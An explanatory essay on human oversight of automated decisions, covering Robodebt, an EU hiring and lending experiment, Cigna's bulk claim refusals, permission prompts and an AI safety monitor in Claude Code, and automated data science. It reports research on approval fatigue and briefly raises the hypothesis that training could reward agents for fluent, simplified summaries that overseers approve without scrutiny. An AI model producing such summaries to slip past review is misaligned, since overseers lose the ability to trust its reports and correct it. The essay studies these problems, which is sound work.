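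Robodebt was also not AI in the usual sense. Its software applied a one-line rule and learned nothing from data, so it is weak evidence about machine learning. Someone with a year of payslips and a calculator could have exposed the flaw in averaging in a few minutes, while errors in machine learning can be much harder to find.

Automation could also have supplied the missing facts. Australian employers now report wages to the tax office electronically each payday, and since 2020 the welfare agency has used these data to fill in recipients' fortnightly income reports for them to check. With such data, a fully automated review would have found that the honest fruit picker owed nothing and the dishonest one owed A$6,500.

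RMIT's *Robodebt Royal Commission final report is handed down* quotes the researcher Nataliya Ilyushina as saying that it was "not the machine that failed" but human judgement about what the machine could do. This is right about the averaging rule, but it understates automation's role. The department could not have reviewed 783,000 cases a year if its officers had still written to employers. Its savings depended on dropping that check, and software let it apply the cheaper method to hundreds of thousands of people before anyone stopped it.

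### The caseworker, the lawyer and the appeal

Caseworkers would have prevented much of the harm if they had kept the powers they had before 2015. Having them only approve the software's debts would have achieved little. The officer who reassessed Ms H's case had the file and still got it wrong. Caseworkers could also have warned about the method itself, and some tried. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, wrote to the head of the department about wrong debts in early 2017, but the scheme continued. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that the agency consult frontline staff when designing new programmes and give them better ways to report problems afterwards.

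Legal advice could have stopped the scheme before the first letter went out. Australian social security law already allowed computer programs to make decisions, so the legal problem was the use of averaged income to calculate debts. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the legislation, advised that debts based on averaging would not comply with it. Officials went ahead anyway and told ministers in their proposal that no change in the law was needed. In 2018 an outside law firm also concluded that the method was unlawful, but the department left the firm's advice in draft. The Commission therefore recommended that new policy proposals include any legal advice on whether they need a change in the law, and that departments record their reasons when they don't have draft advice finalised.

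A workable appeal would have come later, but it would not have depended on officials wanting to hear bad news. It requires a person to review the case using the payslips. Ms D asked for a review online and, by her account, received a text message at two o'clock the next morning saying that the decision stood. When a specialist later recalculated her debt from her payslips, it fell from A$2,203.24 to A$332.21. But such a review helps only the person who asks for it. Before he wrote about the reforms, Carney sat on the tribunal that heard benefit appeals, and in 2017 he ruled in several cases that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The department did not challenge his rulings in a higher forum, and it went on using the method. Other recipients never learned of the rulings because the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level.

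Outside oversight failed in a similar way. Glenn's 2017 investigation led to clearer letters and better telephone support, but it accepted averaging as a basis for debts. In April 2019 the Commonwealth Ombudsman (2019) reported "significant progress" on its recommendations, seven months before the government conceded that the debts had no lawful basis.

Of the three, the lawyer had the best chance of preventing the harm, because one correct decision at the start would have protected everyone, including people who never opened the letter. Lawyers gave the right advice but had no power to stop the scheme. An appeal would have been the next best safeguard if a ruling against the method had obliged the department to suspend it for everyone.

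## Recruiters, insurance doctors and users of AI agents: what people do when asked to approve

Reviewers who have the power to disagree with a machine may rely on it too much, or they may reject its advice even when it is better than their own judgement. The first error is automation bias, which Article 14 of the AI Act is meant to make overseers aware of. The second is algorithm aversion. Evidence from hiring, lending and programming shows both errors. In health insurance, reviewers may hardly have had the chance to form a judgement.

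### Hiring and lending in Italy and Germany

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, tested whether professionals correct discriminatory recommendations. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 1,411 people in the two countries, half from human resources and half from banking.

The researchers first needed applicants whose performance they could measure. In February 2023, 528 members of the public did two tasks. In the first, which stood in for doing a job, they added up sets of four numbers for five minutes. In the second, they received a loan of 100 experimental units, worth €4.30. An investment turned the loan into 300 units, and they chose how much to pay back.

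The team then trained models to predict who would do well, as described in its conference paper, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. The "fair" models used age, education, income and an interview score. The "generic" models also used gender and nationality, and favoured men strongly and Germans somewhat less strongly.

That summer, each professional made twelve choices, each between two applicants. Recruiters earned more if the person they hired had completed more sums, and bankers earned more if their borrower had repaid more. For each applicant, 477 professionals saw the generic model's grades, 474 saw the fair model's, and 460 had no AI. The researchers told those using the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

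The overseers did not correct the discrimination. Without AI, the professionals tended to favour women and Germans. With the generic model, they discriminated against women and Italians. The fair model removed the gender bias but did not reduce the nationality bias.

The models nevertheless had little influence on the professionals' choices, so automation bias describes their behaviour poorly. Even when a model rated one applicant two grades above the other, the largest possible gap, the professionals chose the better-rated one only about 55 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. They followed the fair model no more often than the generic one, and Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that they showed algorithm aversion. The models' small influence could still reverse the gender bias, presumably because the professionals' own bias was small too.

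This explains why the researchers' own summaries seem to conflict, though both fit the data. The EU Policy Lab (2024), which ran the study, wrote that overseers "largely ignored AI advice". In *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), it warned that human oversight may even perpetuate discrimination.

The professionals instead partly followed their own preferences, which they had stated before making their choices. On average, Germans preferred Germans and Italians preferred Italians, and these preferences influenced their choices equally with the fair model, the generic model and no model. The 13 volunteers in later interviews and workshops saw themselves as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They thought they could judge an applicant's "soft" qualities better than AI could, but wanted clearer guidance on when to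 overrule it and feedback on whether they had been right.

Deciding independently cost them money. The table shows the average result of the applicants they chose and of those the model would have chosen.

| | Without AI | With the generic model | If they had always followed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters: sums completed by the person hired | 59.1 | 59.9 | 64.8 |
| Bankers: units repaid on a loan of 100 | 109.1 | 109.8 | 119.8 |

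Without AI, the professionals did no better than if they had picked applicants at random. The comparison may overstate the model's performance, because the researchers did not evaluate it on a separate set of applicants. It also puts the professionals at a disadvantage, because recruiters' work does not teach them to guess from someone's age and income how fast they can add numbers. Recruiters normally read CVs and meet applicants, and may do better that way.

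The warning's failure is more likely to matter outside the laboratory, where a line about automation bias in a manual may have as little effect. The researchers had told participants plainly that the generic model could lead them to discriminate, yet those participants followed it as often as others followed the fair model, and rated it no less fair.

### Cigna: 1.2 seconds per claim

Many American states require a health insurer's doctor to review a claim before the insurer refuses it on medical grounds. In March 2023 ProPublica, an investigative newsroom, and The Capitol Forum reported on how Cigna, one of the largest insurers, had organised this work. A nurse and a doctor normally examined each doubtful claim. Processing a refusal could cost a few hundred dollars, so it made more sense to pay for cheap tests.

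Under a system called PXDX, short for procedure-to-diagnosis, Cigna listed the tests and treatments it considered acceptable for particular diagnoses. Software picked out claims that didn't match the list, and the company's doctors signed the refusals in batches. A former Cigna doctor told ProPublica that it took "all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time". According to internal documents, doctors refused more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022 and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

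At that speed, the 300,000 refusals took about 100 hours of doctors' time. Cigna set a target on its dashboards of four minutes for approving an expensive procedure in advance, according to a later ProPublica story reposted by PNHP, a doctors' campaign group. At four minutes each, the 300,000 refusals would have taken 20,000 hours. A former medical director recalled colleagues complaining that even four minutes was too short to do the job well.

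One of the refused claims was for a $350 blood test. Nick van Terheyden, a physician, had bone pain, and his doctor suspected a lack of vitamin D. The test confirmed it, but Cigna called the test medically unnecessary. When he appealed, another Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, even though the test was meant to find out whether he had one. Seven months after the test, an independent reviewer read his records and sided with him. Cigna estimated that only 5 per cent of patients would appeal against a PXDX refusal.

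Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete", and told Becker's, in *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them*, that it categorically disagreed with this "mischaracterization". It said the system was meant to speed up payment for routine screenings and did not deny anyone care, because the reviews took place after treatment. In court papers, Cigna (2025) denies that PXDX is an "algorithm". In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), which sets out both sides' positions, it calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate and says its doctors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before agreeing to a refusal. It says they could work efficiently because the policies already reflected the medical literature.

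This last argument has some merit. If doctors have written a sound policy and a claim plainly falls outside it, another doctor adds little by reading the file, because the medical judgement went into the policy. But van Terheyden's claim looked wrong only because the codes did not include his doctor's reason for ordering the test, and someone had to open the file to find it.

Patients sued Cigna in California in 2023. In March 2025, Judge Dale Drozd of the US District Court for the Eastern District of California ruled on Cigna's request to end the case, in the *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*. He dismissed the claims for wrongly denied benefits because the patients had not identified terms of their insurance plans that entitled them to payment. He let some of them continue with claims that Cigna had breached its duties to them and broken California's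 unfair competition law. In a passage quoted by Courthouse News, he rejected the idea that it is enough if "a medical director pushes the button", because this conflicts with the plan's plain language.

That ruling assumes the patients' allegations are true, and no court has yet decided whether they are. By August 2026 Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The two sides proposed that written arguments about whether the patients can sue as a group continue until March 2027. A similar case is under way in Connecticut. In other such suits, insurers have denied that an algorithm handled the patient's claim, which is hard for a patient to disprove, as Bloomberg Government's *AI, Algorithm-Based Health Insurer Denials Pose New Legal Threat* explains.

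If ProPublica's figures are right, the doctors' psychology hardly matters, because nobody can assess a medical claim in 1.2 seconds. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team built PXDX, told ProPublica that its refusals were "not reviewed by a doc or nurse or anything like that". On his account, the software made the decisions and doctors signed them to meet a legal requirement. The number of wrong refusals is unknown. ProPublica reported that, according to a congressional letter to Cigna, about 80 per cent of certain other denials were overturned, but those concerned approval before treatment and may not be comparable.

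### Permission prompts in AI agents

AI agents ask for approval far more often than any insurer does. Claude Code, an agent made by the AI company Anthropic, edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer to complete a task she gives it. In its cautious setting, it asks for permission before running many of these commands, which is level 5 on the ten-level scale.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts switched off, and 62 per cent of users have at some point switched them off or told the agent not to ask again about commands of a given type.

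An approval rate of 97 per cent doesn't prove that people are careless, because a very careful user would also approve nearly all commands if nearly all were harmless. To find out whether people were careless, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for what they knew only as a coding study. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command.

Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. They caught about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5 per cent after 50 or more earlier prompts. The decline is consistent with approval fatigue, in which people who must repeatedly approve things stop paying attention to them.

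Anthropic gave the same commands to auto mode, in which a second AI system checks each action and blocks the risky ones. Auto mode blocked 937 of them, or 89 per cent, and missed 116. The testers caught only 6 of those 116, so asking a person to approve commands as well would have raised the catch rate from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent.

These figures come from a company that was defending a change to its own product and does not report how many harmless commands auto mode blocks by mistake. The testers also had no project of their own to lose, but they knew that someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful. The catch rate of 13.6 per cent is also so low that it would still be poor after correcting for a moderate bias in the test.

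Data from real use suggest the same thing, though less clearly. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. An AI model graded the sessions, and people may choose different modes for different kinds of work.

Users behave quite differently when Claude Code shows them a plan before it starts, rejecting 39 per cent of plans. This may be because plans are worse than commands, or more a matter of taste. But the user can also judge a plan, because it concerns what she wants done, and she can still change the result with little effort. Rejecting a plan and asking for another is closer to participation than to approval.

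Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans from 14 August 2026, and announced in October that it would extend this to most of its Claude apps. It still advises people to review the agent's actions themselves when these could seriously affect live systems. That advice seems inconsistent with Anthropic's own results, unless such reviews are rare enough for people to stay alert.

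### Does oversight wear down the overseer?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the problem gets worse with time. They summarise their thesis as "oversight degrades the overseer". Their position paper reviews other people's research and contains no new experiment.

AI agents need oversight while they are working. They can delete files or make payments, so a check of the final output may come too late, and developers can't test every sequence of actions in advance. But users have to pursue their own goals while following a fast stream of plans and tool calls and judging each request as an expert would. They cope by taking shortcuts. In one study, experienced programmers treated an agent's plan as a faithful account of what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests.

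The longer-term part of the argument goes back to Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who described the "ironies of automation" in 1983. The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, so she is least prepared when a rare emergency requires her. Mitchell and colleagues expect the same to happen to people who oversee agents. Someone who stops writing code gradually loses the knowledge needed to spot bad code, and a beginner may never acquire it.

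They also describe a feedback loop. Developers use people's approvals to train and evaluate AI systems. If tired users approve whatever reads fluently, training may reward agents for confident, simplified summaries that are easy to approve without scrutiny, which would make later oversight worse. The loop is a hypothesis, but careless feedback does occur. McClune recounts a 404 Media report that OpenAI contractors hired to grade AI answers had lost their jobs for letting AI do the grading.

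Anthropic's testers became less careful within a single session, which supports the claim about fatigue but not the one about lasting loss of skill. Much of the research on weaker thinking that Mitchell and colleagues cite concerns people who use AI for their own work, such as writing essays, rather than people who supervise it. A later section covers more direct evidence of lost skill, from doctors who examine the bowel with AI support. A person who oversees agents but still writes code every week might lose very little skill.

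Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections. The first is that users will adapt, as they did when they learned to distrust search results. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, whereas an agent acts, and that agents change faster than habits. The second is that better explanations will solve the problem. They accept that explanations help, but point out that people rarely read them closely and that explanations can be wrong. The third is that well-aligned AI will make oversight unnecessary. They answer that nobody has shown this, and that agents serving people with conflicting needs will always fail some of them.

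This last reply is less convincing for small, frequent decisions, where Anthropic's second AI system already outperforms the user. It is more convincing for deciding what the agent should be doing, which a safety check on single commands doesn't address.

### How a reviewer can add errors

Missing errors is only half of the problem, because reviewers also overturn correct results. Suppose software produces 2,000 outputs, of which 100 are wrong. A reviewer corrects 30 of the wrong ones, but also overturns 95 of the 1,900 right ones:

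Errors after review: 100 − 30 + 95 = 165

The reviewer corrects 30 per cent of the errors and overturns only 5 per cent of the correct outputs, but the error rate still rises from 5 to 8.25 per cent. Correct outputs outnumber wrong ones by 19 to 1, so review reduces errors only if she corrects wrong outputs at more than 19 times the rate at which she overturns correct ones. She corrects them at only 6 times that rate.

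Several changes would reverse the result:

- She overturns fewer than 30 correct outputs, which is less than 1.6 per cent of them.
- The software is worse. At her present rates, review breaks even when 286 of the 2,000 outputs are wrong, or about 14 per cent.
- She reviews only doubtful cases. If the software flags 200 outputs that contain 60 of the errors, she corrects 18 and spoils 7, and the total falls to 89.
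- A colleague checks the 125 outputs she changed. If he keeps her 30 corrections and restores 80 of the 95 correct results, 85 errors remain.

Catching more errors would hardly help by itself, since she would have to correct more than 95 of the 100. By the same calculation, review becomes more likely to do harm as software improves, unless reviewers improve too. Gaudeul et al. recommend something like the colleague's check, because the professionals in their experiment overrode the fair model partly to suit their own preferences.

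Errors are seldom equally bad, but counting them treats them as if they were. A programmer who blocks a harmless command loses a minute, but if she approves the deletion of a customer database, her company may lose months of work. Her review is worthwhile as long as a missed error does more than about three times as much harm as a needless correction, since she makes 95 needless corrections to prevent 30 missed errors. In hiring, the two kinds of error are closer in severity, because an unjustified rejection and an unjustified offer both harm someone.

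Experiments often find that a person and a machine together do worse than the machine alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but about 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. The combination tended to fall short when people made decisions and to do better when they created something, such as a text, though few experiments tested creative work.

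When people working alone outperformed the AI, adding the AI usually improved the result, perhaps because they could tell when to use its advice. But when the AI did better alone, adding a person usually made the result worse.

Those experiments tested systems that are several generations old. The Joint Research Centre's recruiters and bankers used a simple model and fit the pattern, since they gained almost nothing from advice that was better than their own choices. Anthropic's much newer comparison partly fits it. The testers would have added 6 catches to the software's 937, but the company did not measure how many harmless commands they would also have blocked. The pattern suggests that human reviewers will more often make results worse if AI keeps getting better at a given decision. That alone doesn't justify ending human review, because accuracy isn't the only reason to give someone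 a hearing.

### Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green, an American scholar of technology policy, argued in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that such findings undermine laws and policies that call for people to oversee algorithms used by governments. He reviewed 41 of these policies. Some restrict decisions made solely by machine, some require that an official be able to overrule the algorithm, and others require that the official's involvement be meaningful.

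Green objects that people mostly cannot do what these policies require, for reasons like those above, and that the policies legitimise flawed systems. An agency that wants to use a doubtful algorithm can answer its critics by pointing to the official who has the last word. If the algorithm then harms someone, that official takes the blame, rather than the managers who bought the system or the company that sold it. On this view, an oversight rule can be worse than none, because without it the agency would have to justify using the algorithm.

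He proposes to replace this with institutional oversight, in two stages. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and show evidence that any human oversight it plans will work. The public or its representatives would then have to review and approve this justification before the agency could use the algorithm.

Cigna is a private company, but its case illustrates the argument about legitimacy. Requiring a doctor to decide did not stop the company from refusing claims in bulk. According to the former official who helped conceive the programme, some people at Cigna thought it might be in a legal grey zone, and the legal department approved it. An institution that wanted evidence would have asked how many mistakes the doctors caught at 1.2 seconds per claim.

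Institutions also fail. Australia's Ombudsman examined Robodebt in 2017 and accepted the averaging rule that made the scheme unlawful. Green's proposal would have improved on this by putting the burden of proof on the department before the first letter went out, but it would still have depended on a reviewer who asked about the rule as well as the wording of the letters.

A body that approves systems also can't see individual cases. It can find out that a credit model is right 95 per cent of the time and that it treats seasonal workers badly, but it can't ask one fruit picker for her payslips. Green proposes that we stop assuming human review works, not that we abolish it. His standard should also apply to decisions made without an algorithm. If an agency rejects an algorithm because nobody can oversee it well, officials will decide instead, and they may be as biased as the bankers and recruiters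 in the European experiment.

### Which remedies have researchers tested?

Mitchell and colleagues list more than twenty proposed ways to make reviewers more attentive, most of which come from research on other kinds of automation. The evidence for them varies a great deal.

The best-tested idea is friction, or making people think before they can accept a result. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) asked 199 people to cut carbohydrates from meals with the help of an AI system that was sometimes wrong. Some had to decide before they saw its suggestion, some had to wait for it, and others saw it only if they asked. These designs reduced overreliance compared with showing the suggestion and an explanation. Participants liked the most effective designs least, and people who enjoy thinking hard benefited most.

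Friction at every step can therefore backfire. Gusto, a software company, told Anthropic that permission fatigue was pushing its engineers towards turning the checks off entirely. Mitchell and colleagues recommend saving friction for consequential actions, where the agent might ask the user what assumption their approval rests on.

Judging before seeing the AI's output protects people from anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first figure they hear. It does less to prevent prejudice. A recruiter who prefers applicants from her own country will still prefer them if she decides first, but a record of her judgement would let someone else discover the bias.

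Rotation and breaks are meant to counter fatigue, but Anthropic's data suggest that even a fresh reviewer every hour would miss most dangerous commands. Early in a session, testers caught only about 17 per cent of them.

| Remedy | Evidence so far | Open question |
|---|---|---|
| Friction at key points | Reduced overreliance in a controlled experiment | Does it still work after months of daily use? |
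| Judging before seeing the output | One of the designs in the same experiment | Does it help reviewers whose own judgement is poor? |
| Rotation and breaks | Indirect: testers caught fewer dangerous commands as prompts added up | Does a break restore attention to permission prompts? |
| Fewer but deeper reviews | Indirect: users reject 39 per cent of plans but 3 per cent of permission prompts | Are the plans they reject the bad ones? |
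| Planting known errors | Measured attention in Anthropic's study | Does regular use make reviewers more careful? |

Planting known errors can become a form of surveillance. Mitchell and colleagues warn that an employer might use the results to judge staff, and that reviewers may learn to look for planted errors instead of real ones. They also want employers to drop output targets that punish careful work. Cigna's doctors received a monthly scorecard showing how many PXDX cases they had cleared, and such a scorecard gives reviewers a reason to clear cases without opening the files.

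Doing fewer but deeper reviews is the most obviously practical option, because it fits the time people have. Suppose the bank's software refuses 300 applications a day, and an officer needs ten minutes to read a file and form her own view before she sees the model's estimate. Reading them all would take 50 hours, and she can read only 48 in an eight-hour day, so the bank has to choose which ones. It could start with applicants who object and those close to the approval cutoff, then add a few at random to find mistakes that neither the applicants nor the software would have flagged.

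## Automated data science: the argument that full pipelines take choices away from analysts

A loan officer can form her own view of an applicant by reading the file before she sees the model's estimate, but she has no say in how the bank's analysts built the model. Automated data science software can now make most of the analysts' choices too, from preparing the data to selecting the model. AutoML (automated machine learning) is the part that builds models. Critics argue that such software reduces analysts' agency, even if an analyst still signs off on the result.

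### A search for the highest score

AutoML works by trial and error. Suppose the bank has records of 50,000 past loans. The software fits a model to 40,000 of them, predicts which of the other 10,000 borrowers repaid, and gives the model a score for how well its predictions match what happened. Then it changes something and tries again. It might have three ways to fill in missing values, four sets of features (the quantities a model takes into account, such as debt divided by income), five kinds of model, and 20 settings for each kind:

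3 × 4 × 5 × 20 = 1,200 possible pipelines

The software keeps the pipeline with the highest score. Real tools often have far more candidates than they can try, so users limit the search or stop it after a set time. One user quoted in *Whither AutoML?* (Xin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) said that without such limits, "you will be there for years and years searching for models".

The first AutoML tools only adjusted a model's settings. Later ones also cleaned data, built features and deployed the model. In *Fits and Starts*, Crisan and Fiore-Gartland (2021) distinguish fixed pipelines, which apply the same steps to every dataset, from variable pipelines, which search for steps that suit the data and the user's goal.

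Someone has to choose the score or accept the tool's default before the search begins. Suppose two models make different mistakes on 1,000 past borrowers, 900 of whom repaid.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses people who repaid | 40 | 90 |
| Accepts people who did not repay | 40 | 10 |
| Score 1: number of errors | 80 | 100 |
| Score 2: an unpaid loan counts as five errors | 40 + 5 × 40 = 240 | 90 + 5 × 10 = 140 |

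Lower is better on both scores. The search selects model A under the first score and model B under the second, and model B rejects 50 more applicants who would have repaid. More computing power wouldn't help choose between the scores, because that choice depends on what the bank owes its applicants and its owners.

### Eight stages, and a choice at each

*Visualization and Automation in Data Science* (Rogers, Anastacio and colleagues, 2024) divides data science into eight stages. The table applies them to a hypothetical hospital that can send nurses to visit 500 patients at home and wants to find the patients who most need a visit.

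| Stage | A choice that depends on context | Three defensible options |
|---|---|---|
| Data acquisition | Whose records to use | The hospital's own patients; everyone registered with a local doctor; everyone a health insurer covers |
| Data preparation | What a blank blood-pressure reading means | Leave the patient out; fill in the average; treat the blank as information |
| Data exploration | Whether 90 emergency visits in a year is a typing error | Keep the patient; remove him; look up his file |
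| Feature engineering | Which outcome stands for need | Next year's medical costs; days in hospital; a doctor's rating |
| Model selection and training | How complicated the model may be | A points table; a set of decision trees; a blend of many models |
| Result analysis and validation | Which error matters more | Missing someone who needs a nurse; visiting someone who doesn't; both equally |
| Result communication | What the nurses see | A ranked list; a probability for each patient; a list with reasons |
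| Post-deployment monitoring | When to rebuild the model | Every year; when accuracy falls; when the mix of patients changes |

To choose well, an analyst needs to know things about the hospital that may not be in the data. A blank blood-pressure reading could mean that the patient looked healthy, or that she never came to her appointment. Medical costs are a convenient measure of need, but a patient who can't get to a doctor will have low costs however ill she is. Averaging annual incomes in Robodebt was a similar choice, made during data preparation.

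A pipeline with three options at each of eight stages allows 3⁸ = 6,561 possible analyses. The doctor who approves the project sees the patient list from only one of them.

That figure somewhat overstates the problem. The last two choices come after the software has produced its first list of patients, so that list depends only on the first six, which have 3⁶ = 729 combinations. Some options are incompatible, and many combinations might select nearly the same patients. But the doctor can't tell from one list whether the other combinations would produce similar lists or completely different ones.

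### The argument in four steps

Rogers and colleagues warn that automation may diminish human agency. The reasoning behind this worry has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Complex data require choices that depend on context.
2. An automated pipeline makes these choices out of sight.
3. A person who sees only the result can't contest choices she doesn't know about.
4. Her agency therefore shrinks, even if she signs the result.

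The first premise is true of only some choices. Deciding which measure should stand for need requires knowledge of patients and a view about what the hospital is for. But when an analyst chooses whether a model should combine 200 or 300 decision trees, she usually has no reason to prefer either number except that it scores better. Software that makes this choice for her saves her some tedious work and takes away hardly any agency.

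The second premise is true of some products but not others. When Xin and colleagues compared cloud services, Google's tool didn't let users choose the type of model or look inside it, while Amazon's let them export the code and intermediate results. Both tools automated the search, so hiding the model was a design decision and not a necessary result of automation.

Archambault, Beecham and colleagues (2024), in *Some risks and opportunities of automated data analysis*, give a more formal account of what the third premise is about. An analyst applies a series of operations f₁, f₂, …, fₙ to the data D. Each gives an intermediate output yᵢ = fᵢ(D), such as a chart, an average or a fitted model. She then interprets all these outputs together to reach a conclusion K:

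K = f_human(y₁, y₂, …, yₙ)

In a fully automated analysis, software chooses the operations and interprets their outputs, so K = f_assistant(y₁, y₂, …, yₙ). The person supplies a question and perhaps some data, and receives K.

Archambault and colleagues doubt that analysts can properly choose what to ask at the start, even though this is the most important choice and full automation seems to leave it to them. Analysts often change direction when they see the early outputs, because the data don't contain what they expected or a chart reminds them of something they know. Archambault and colleagues give the example of an analyst who investigates why a school district's maths results fell between 2018 and 2020. Halfway through, she might notice that several schools had switched to a harder test, and ask a different question. If she received only the final answer, nothing would remind her of the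 test.

The strongest part of the argument is that an analyst can't write down all her relevant knowledge in advance, because she doesn't yet know what will be relevant. Her approval at the end therefore can't fully replace her participation.

The analyst's loss of choice can also affect other people. A patient who isn't on the hospital's list might ask why the hospital measures need by cost. If nobody there knows that the software chose this measure, nobody can answer the patient or reconsider it.

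### Seventy-three teams and one dataset

Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022), in *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, show how much can depend on an analyst's choices. They gave 73 teams of social scientists the same survey data from 31 countries and asked them to test whether more immigration reduces public support for social policies such as pensions and health care. To avoid rewarding any particular result, they made everyone who finished a co-author.

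The teams submitted 1,261 statistical models, no two of them identical. A little over half of the estimates showed no clear effect, about a quarter showed that immigration reduced support for social policies, and 17 per cent showed that it increased support. Some teams drew separate conclusions for two measures of immigration, which made 89 conclusions in all. Of these, 54 rejected the hypothesis, 23 supported it, and 12 were that the data could not test it.

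The organisers then tried to explain the differences between the estimates. They recorded 107 decisions that at least three teams had made, such as which countries to include, but these accounted for only 2.6 per cent of the variation. The researchers' expertise and beliefs accounted for at most 1.2 per cent. Breznau and colleagues attribute the rest to decisions "so minute that they often do not even register as decisions".

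These results support the first premise but weaken the argument about agency. People made all these choices, often without noticing, and automation can't take away a choice that the analyst never knew she had. Anyone who read only one of the 73 analyses would have been in much the same position as the doctor with her single list. Automation puts the analyst in that position too, which is a loss, but a smaller one than the argument suggests if it assumes that she was in full control before.

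The sociologist Per Engzell thinks the spread of results is less alarming than it looks. In *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight* (2023), he objects that the teams tested several hypotheses, because they could combine different measures of immigration with six measures of policy support. Support for pensions may respond differently from support for the unemployed. Breznau and Rinke answer in *Reply to Engzell* (2023) that they wanted to reproduce a common situation in social science, where researchers have a hypothesis and data that seem suitable for testing it.

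A similar dispute concerns an earlier study in which 29 teams tested whether football referees are biased against darker-skinned players. *Marital status and risk of cardiovascular disease*, a multi-analyst study in epidemiology, reports that sociologists later found four different interpretations of the football study's question. If unclear questions explain much of the disagreement, the case for keeping analysts involved is stronger, because someone has to decide what the question means. A pipeline that adopts one of the four interpretations without reporting it makes that important decision for the analyst.

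Most findings depend less on the analyst than the immigration finding does. *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) took one claim from each of 100 published studies and had at least five people independently reanalyse the data for each. Only 34 per cent of the reanalyses gave nearly the same numerical result as the original, but 74 per cent reached the same conclusion, while 24 per cent found no effect or were inconclusive and 2 per cent found the opposite. So an approver who sees only one analysis would often have reached the same conclusion from another, but she can't tell which cases are the exceptions.

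### What analysts said about the tools

Between October 2019 and March 2020, Xin and colleagues interviewed 16 people who had used AutoML in their work. The participants spent about half their time preparing data, and did about four fifths of the preparation tasks by hand. The tools could usually fill in missing values, but several users said a person had to choose the method because the choice depended on the context. On average, participants rated the tools 4.4 out of 5 for ease of use and 2.8 for transparency.

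Six of the 16 users had gone back to building models by hand for critical projects, because they wanted more control or had to justify their decisions. Another user, who said "there is a lot that you let go," couldn't explain to business colleagues how a model reached its decisions without first reading up on the algorithms the tool had tried.

Xin and colleagues concluded that complete automation was infeasible and that people should stop using the name "AutoML". The first conclusion is out of date. In 2026, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, had AI agents design a study, write and run the code, and draw conclusions, all without human intervention.

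Crisan and Fiore-Gartland interviewed 29 people who did or managed data work in organisations, though only eight were using AutoML and ten were experimenting with it. Many worried more about who else would gain control than about losing it themselves. One compared making decisions with models that people don't understand to "giving a loaded gun to a child", and wanted to restrict the tools to data scientists. That restriction may be sensible for safety, but it would also protect data scientists' position. Other participants wanted people to do less. One said that manual steps such as making charts were "getting cut out as much as possible".

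Rogers and colleagues surveyed researchers about each of the eight stages. Respondents wanted more automation at most of them, especially data preparation. They wanted even less human involvement in selecting and training models, already the most automated stage. The exceptions were exploring the data and communicating the results, where most wanted people's role to stay the same or grow, though they welcomed more automation there too.

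Only 11 people answered, five from data visualisation and six from AutoML, so the survey is weak evidence about analysts in general. But even this group, about half of whom design visual tools for people, did not want analysts equally involved at every stage. Their enthusiasm for automating data preparation is hard to reconcile with the first premise, because preparing data includes deciding what a blank value means. A few respondents raised that objection themselves.

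All three studies report opinions. The argument about agency concerns whether analysts who use automated tools can still notice a bad choice and change the result, and none of the studies measured that.

### The case for automating the analysis

The simplest argument for automation is that it saves labour. A data scientist at a travel company told Xin and colleagues that a team had reviewed two or three models by hand, but could compare 50 in the same time with AutoML. Some users reported that development took a tenth as long. Analysts can spend the time saved on choices that need judgement. An analyst who no longer spends weeks on settings could visit the hospital and ask why so many blood-pressure readings are missing. Automation would then give her more influence over the result.

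Automation also makes analyses easier to repeat. A person may forget why she removed 14 patients from a spreadsheet, but software can apply the same rule every time and keep a record of it. One user pointed out that data scientists often change jobs, and that the tool would leave their successors a complete history. Another user's tool wrote the documentation the company needed for legal compliance.

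Automation may also reduce bias, because people tend to use the methods they know and may prefer results that confirm what they believe. A biomedical researcher described AutoML as the "no assumptions approach", because it found models that she would never have tried and that worked better than her usual ones. Researchers disagree about whether analysts' beliefs affect their results. Breznau and colleagues found no significant association in their study, which concerned immigration, but Alizadeh and colleagues cite a later re-analysis of the same data that linked researchers' prior views to their models and conclusions. If the re-analysis is right, software has an advantage over analysts who hold views on immigration policy.

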